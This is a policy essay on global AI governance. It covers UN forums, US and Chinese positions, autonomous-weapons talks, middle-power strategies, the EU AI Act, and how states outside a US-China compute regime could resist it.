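Every member of the United Nations can take part in its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in July 2026. The General Assembly created it in August 2025, along with a panel of forty scientists, and excluded military uses from its work. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI". In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the panel by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against.

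The Dialogue is a poor test of whether a regime fails without a great power, because it can discuss rules but cannot impose them. The strongest countries also give up nothing by accepting equal membership in it. If it gained the power to set limits, countries would probably start arguing over votes and vetoes at once.

In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai, that would help developing countries gain access to the technology. Xi called for shared rules and technical standards at a conference in the city a year later, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). China has good reason to favour broad membership. It is behind in AI, so common rules might restrain the United States more, and countries that adopt Chinese standards may also buy Chinese products. Hosting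 the headquarters would give China some influence even if every member had one vote.

US officials were blunter in a draft letter telling other governments to choose a bloc, though a draft shows only what they were considering. Still, dividing countries into two blocs would leave second-tier states to accept the terms of whichever leader they picked, and it would be a bad basis for a limit that has to cover both blocs.

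Talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action, have made more progress. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, November 2026) reports that governments meeting in Geneva agreed on 21 November to start developing international rules, after thirteen years of discussion. Experts have two years to draft a text. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules, so the conference left open whether the rules would be binding.

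The conference works by consensus, so the United States and Russia could block a treaty using the same right that Belgium and Chile had. This supports the realist claim that strong states resist binding rules on weapons they value, but not the claim that privilege would persuade them to join. Neither country was offering to accept binding rules in exchange for an exemption.

Other states could still go ahead without them. In December 2024 the General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further talks on these weapons, with Russia voting against. A majority that large could write its own treaty, as supporters of the landmine ban did in 1997. The treaty would have the same rules for every member, but it would lack several of the countries most likely to build the weapons.

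### Middle powers and developing countries

Most states have had little say in AI rules. In 2024, a United Nations advisory body looked at seven international AI initiatives outside the UN and found that 118 countries belonged to none of them, while seven countries belonged to all. This helps explain why developing countries tend to favour the UN even though it moves slowly. In July 2025, the leaders of the BRICS group, which includes Brazil, India and South Africa as well as China and Russia, called for the UN to be at the centre of AI governance.

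Richer middle powers worry more about having to take sides. In January 2026 the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, said Canada was working with other democracies to avoid being "forced to choose between hegemons and hyperscalers". Hyperscalers are the companies with the largest data centres. Governments in this position have mostly avoided refusing openly. At an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, more than eighty countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration with no binding commitments.

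Some smaller states have written AI into trade agreements. In 2020, Chile, New Zealand and Singapore signed the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement, which encourages members to adopt ethical frameworks for AI. South Korea joined in 2024. The ten countries then in the Association of Southeast Asian Nations began negotiating a digital economy agreement that would cover AI in 2023, and said in October 2025 that they had largely finished. These provisions encourage cooperation and are far weaker than a cap on training. Trade agreements may still be a good place for stricter rules later, because a member that breaks them can lose access to a market.

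In 2021 China applied to join the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement, whose rules three small countries had already written. This is the reverse of what the realist argument would suggest. But the agreement's obligations are light, and a country may accept equal terms on electronic invoices that it would never accept on frontier AI.

The European Union has gone furthest in binding powerful companies. Its AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. The developer must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents, whether the company is American, Chinese or European. The EU didn't need consent from the United States or China, because it controls access to its own market. But it can't stop a company from training a model elsewhere and keeping it out of Europe, and the law sets no upper limit on training.

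### What second-tier states could do if they refused

If the United States and China agreed on a regime that gave them control and asked everyone else to accept it, a second-tier state that objected could keep using and improving downloadable models. The Paris company Mistral has made its largest model, which has 1 trillion parameters, available for anyone to download (The Next Web, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, October 2026). At one byte per parameter, the model takes up about 1,000 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. It would also just fit in the combined memory of 16 H100 chips (1,280 gigabytes), the largest group that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute draft would leave unmonitored. Nobody can recall copies that have been downloaded, but having a copy does not give a state the next model, so open releases weaken limits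 on use much more than limits on training.

A state needs large numbers of chips for training, and several second-tier states have them or soon will. In October 2025 Nvidia announced plans to supply South Korea's government and companies with more than 260,000 advanced chips. A tenth of them, even if no faster than H100s, could complete a training run of 10^25 operations in about two weeks. Cutting off new chips would not stop that run, but it would hurt more each year as the existing chips wore out and fell behind newer ones.

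Chip-making equipment gives a few states more leverage, because the great powers need it too. The Dutch company ASML makes lithography machines, and Japanese firms supply many of the chemicals and tools that chip factories use with them. So far the two governments have given way to American pressure more often than they have resisted it. The Netherlands has withheld export licences for ASML's most advanced machines to China since 2019, and both countries added restrictions in 2023 after the United States imposed its own. China still provided more than a third of ASML's sales in 2024, mostly of less advanced machines. Reluctant partners may follow such rules without doing much to close the gaps in them.

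Using this leverage openly would risk retaliation. ASML's best machines contain a light source made in California, so the United States could put pressure on the company directly. China can also apply pressure. When the Dutch government took control of the Chinese-owned chipmaker Nexperia in October 2025, China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories, European carmakers ran short of parts, and the Dutch government suspended its order within weeks. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan would be much harder to threaten as a group, but such a group would be difficult to form because Japan, South Korea and Taiwan all rely on the United States for protection.

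Researchers are harder to control than machines. The think tank MacroPolo estimated that institutions in the United States and China employed about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in 2022, leaving about 30 percent elsewhere. A ban on large training runs in those two countries would also put some of their researchers out of work, and a government outside the regime could hire them.

The United States and China could probably enforce a limit on AI for a time without much help. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three quarters of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it had identified and China about 15 percent, leaving roughly a tenth for all other countries. The United States could also block most sales of new chips to a country that refused to join, especially with the cooperation of Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of them.

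That advantage would shrink as training methods improved. If the computation needed for a given capability keeps falling by a factor of three each year, a group of states with a tenth of the leaders' computing power could match today's best systems in about two years without any new chips. The regime could try to slow this by restricting research, but then it would have to monitor laboratories and universities in the countries that had rejected it.
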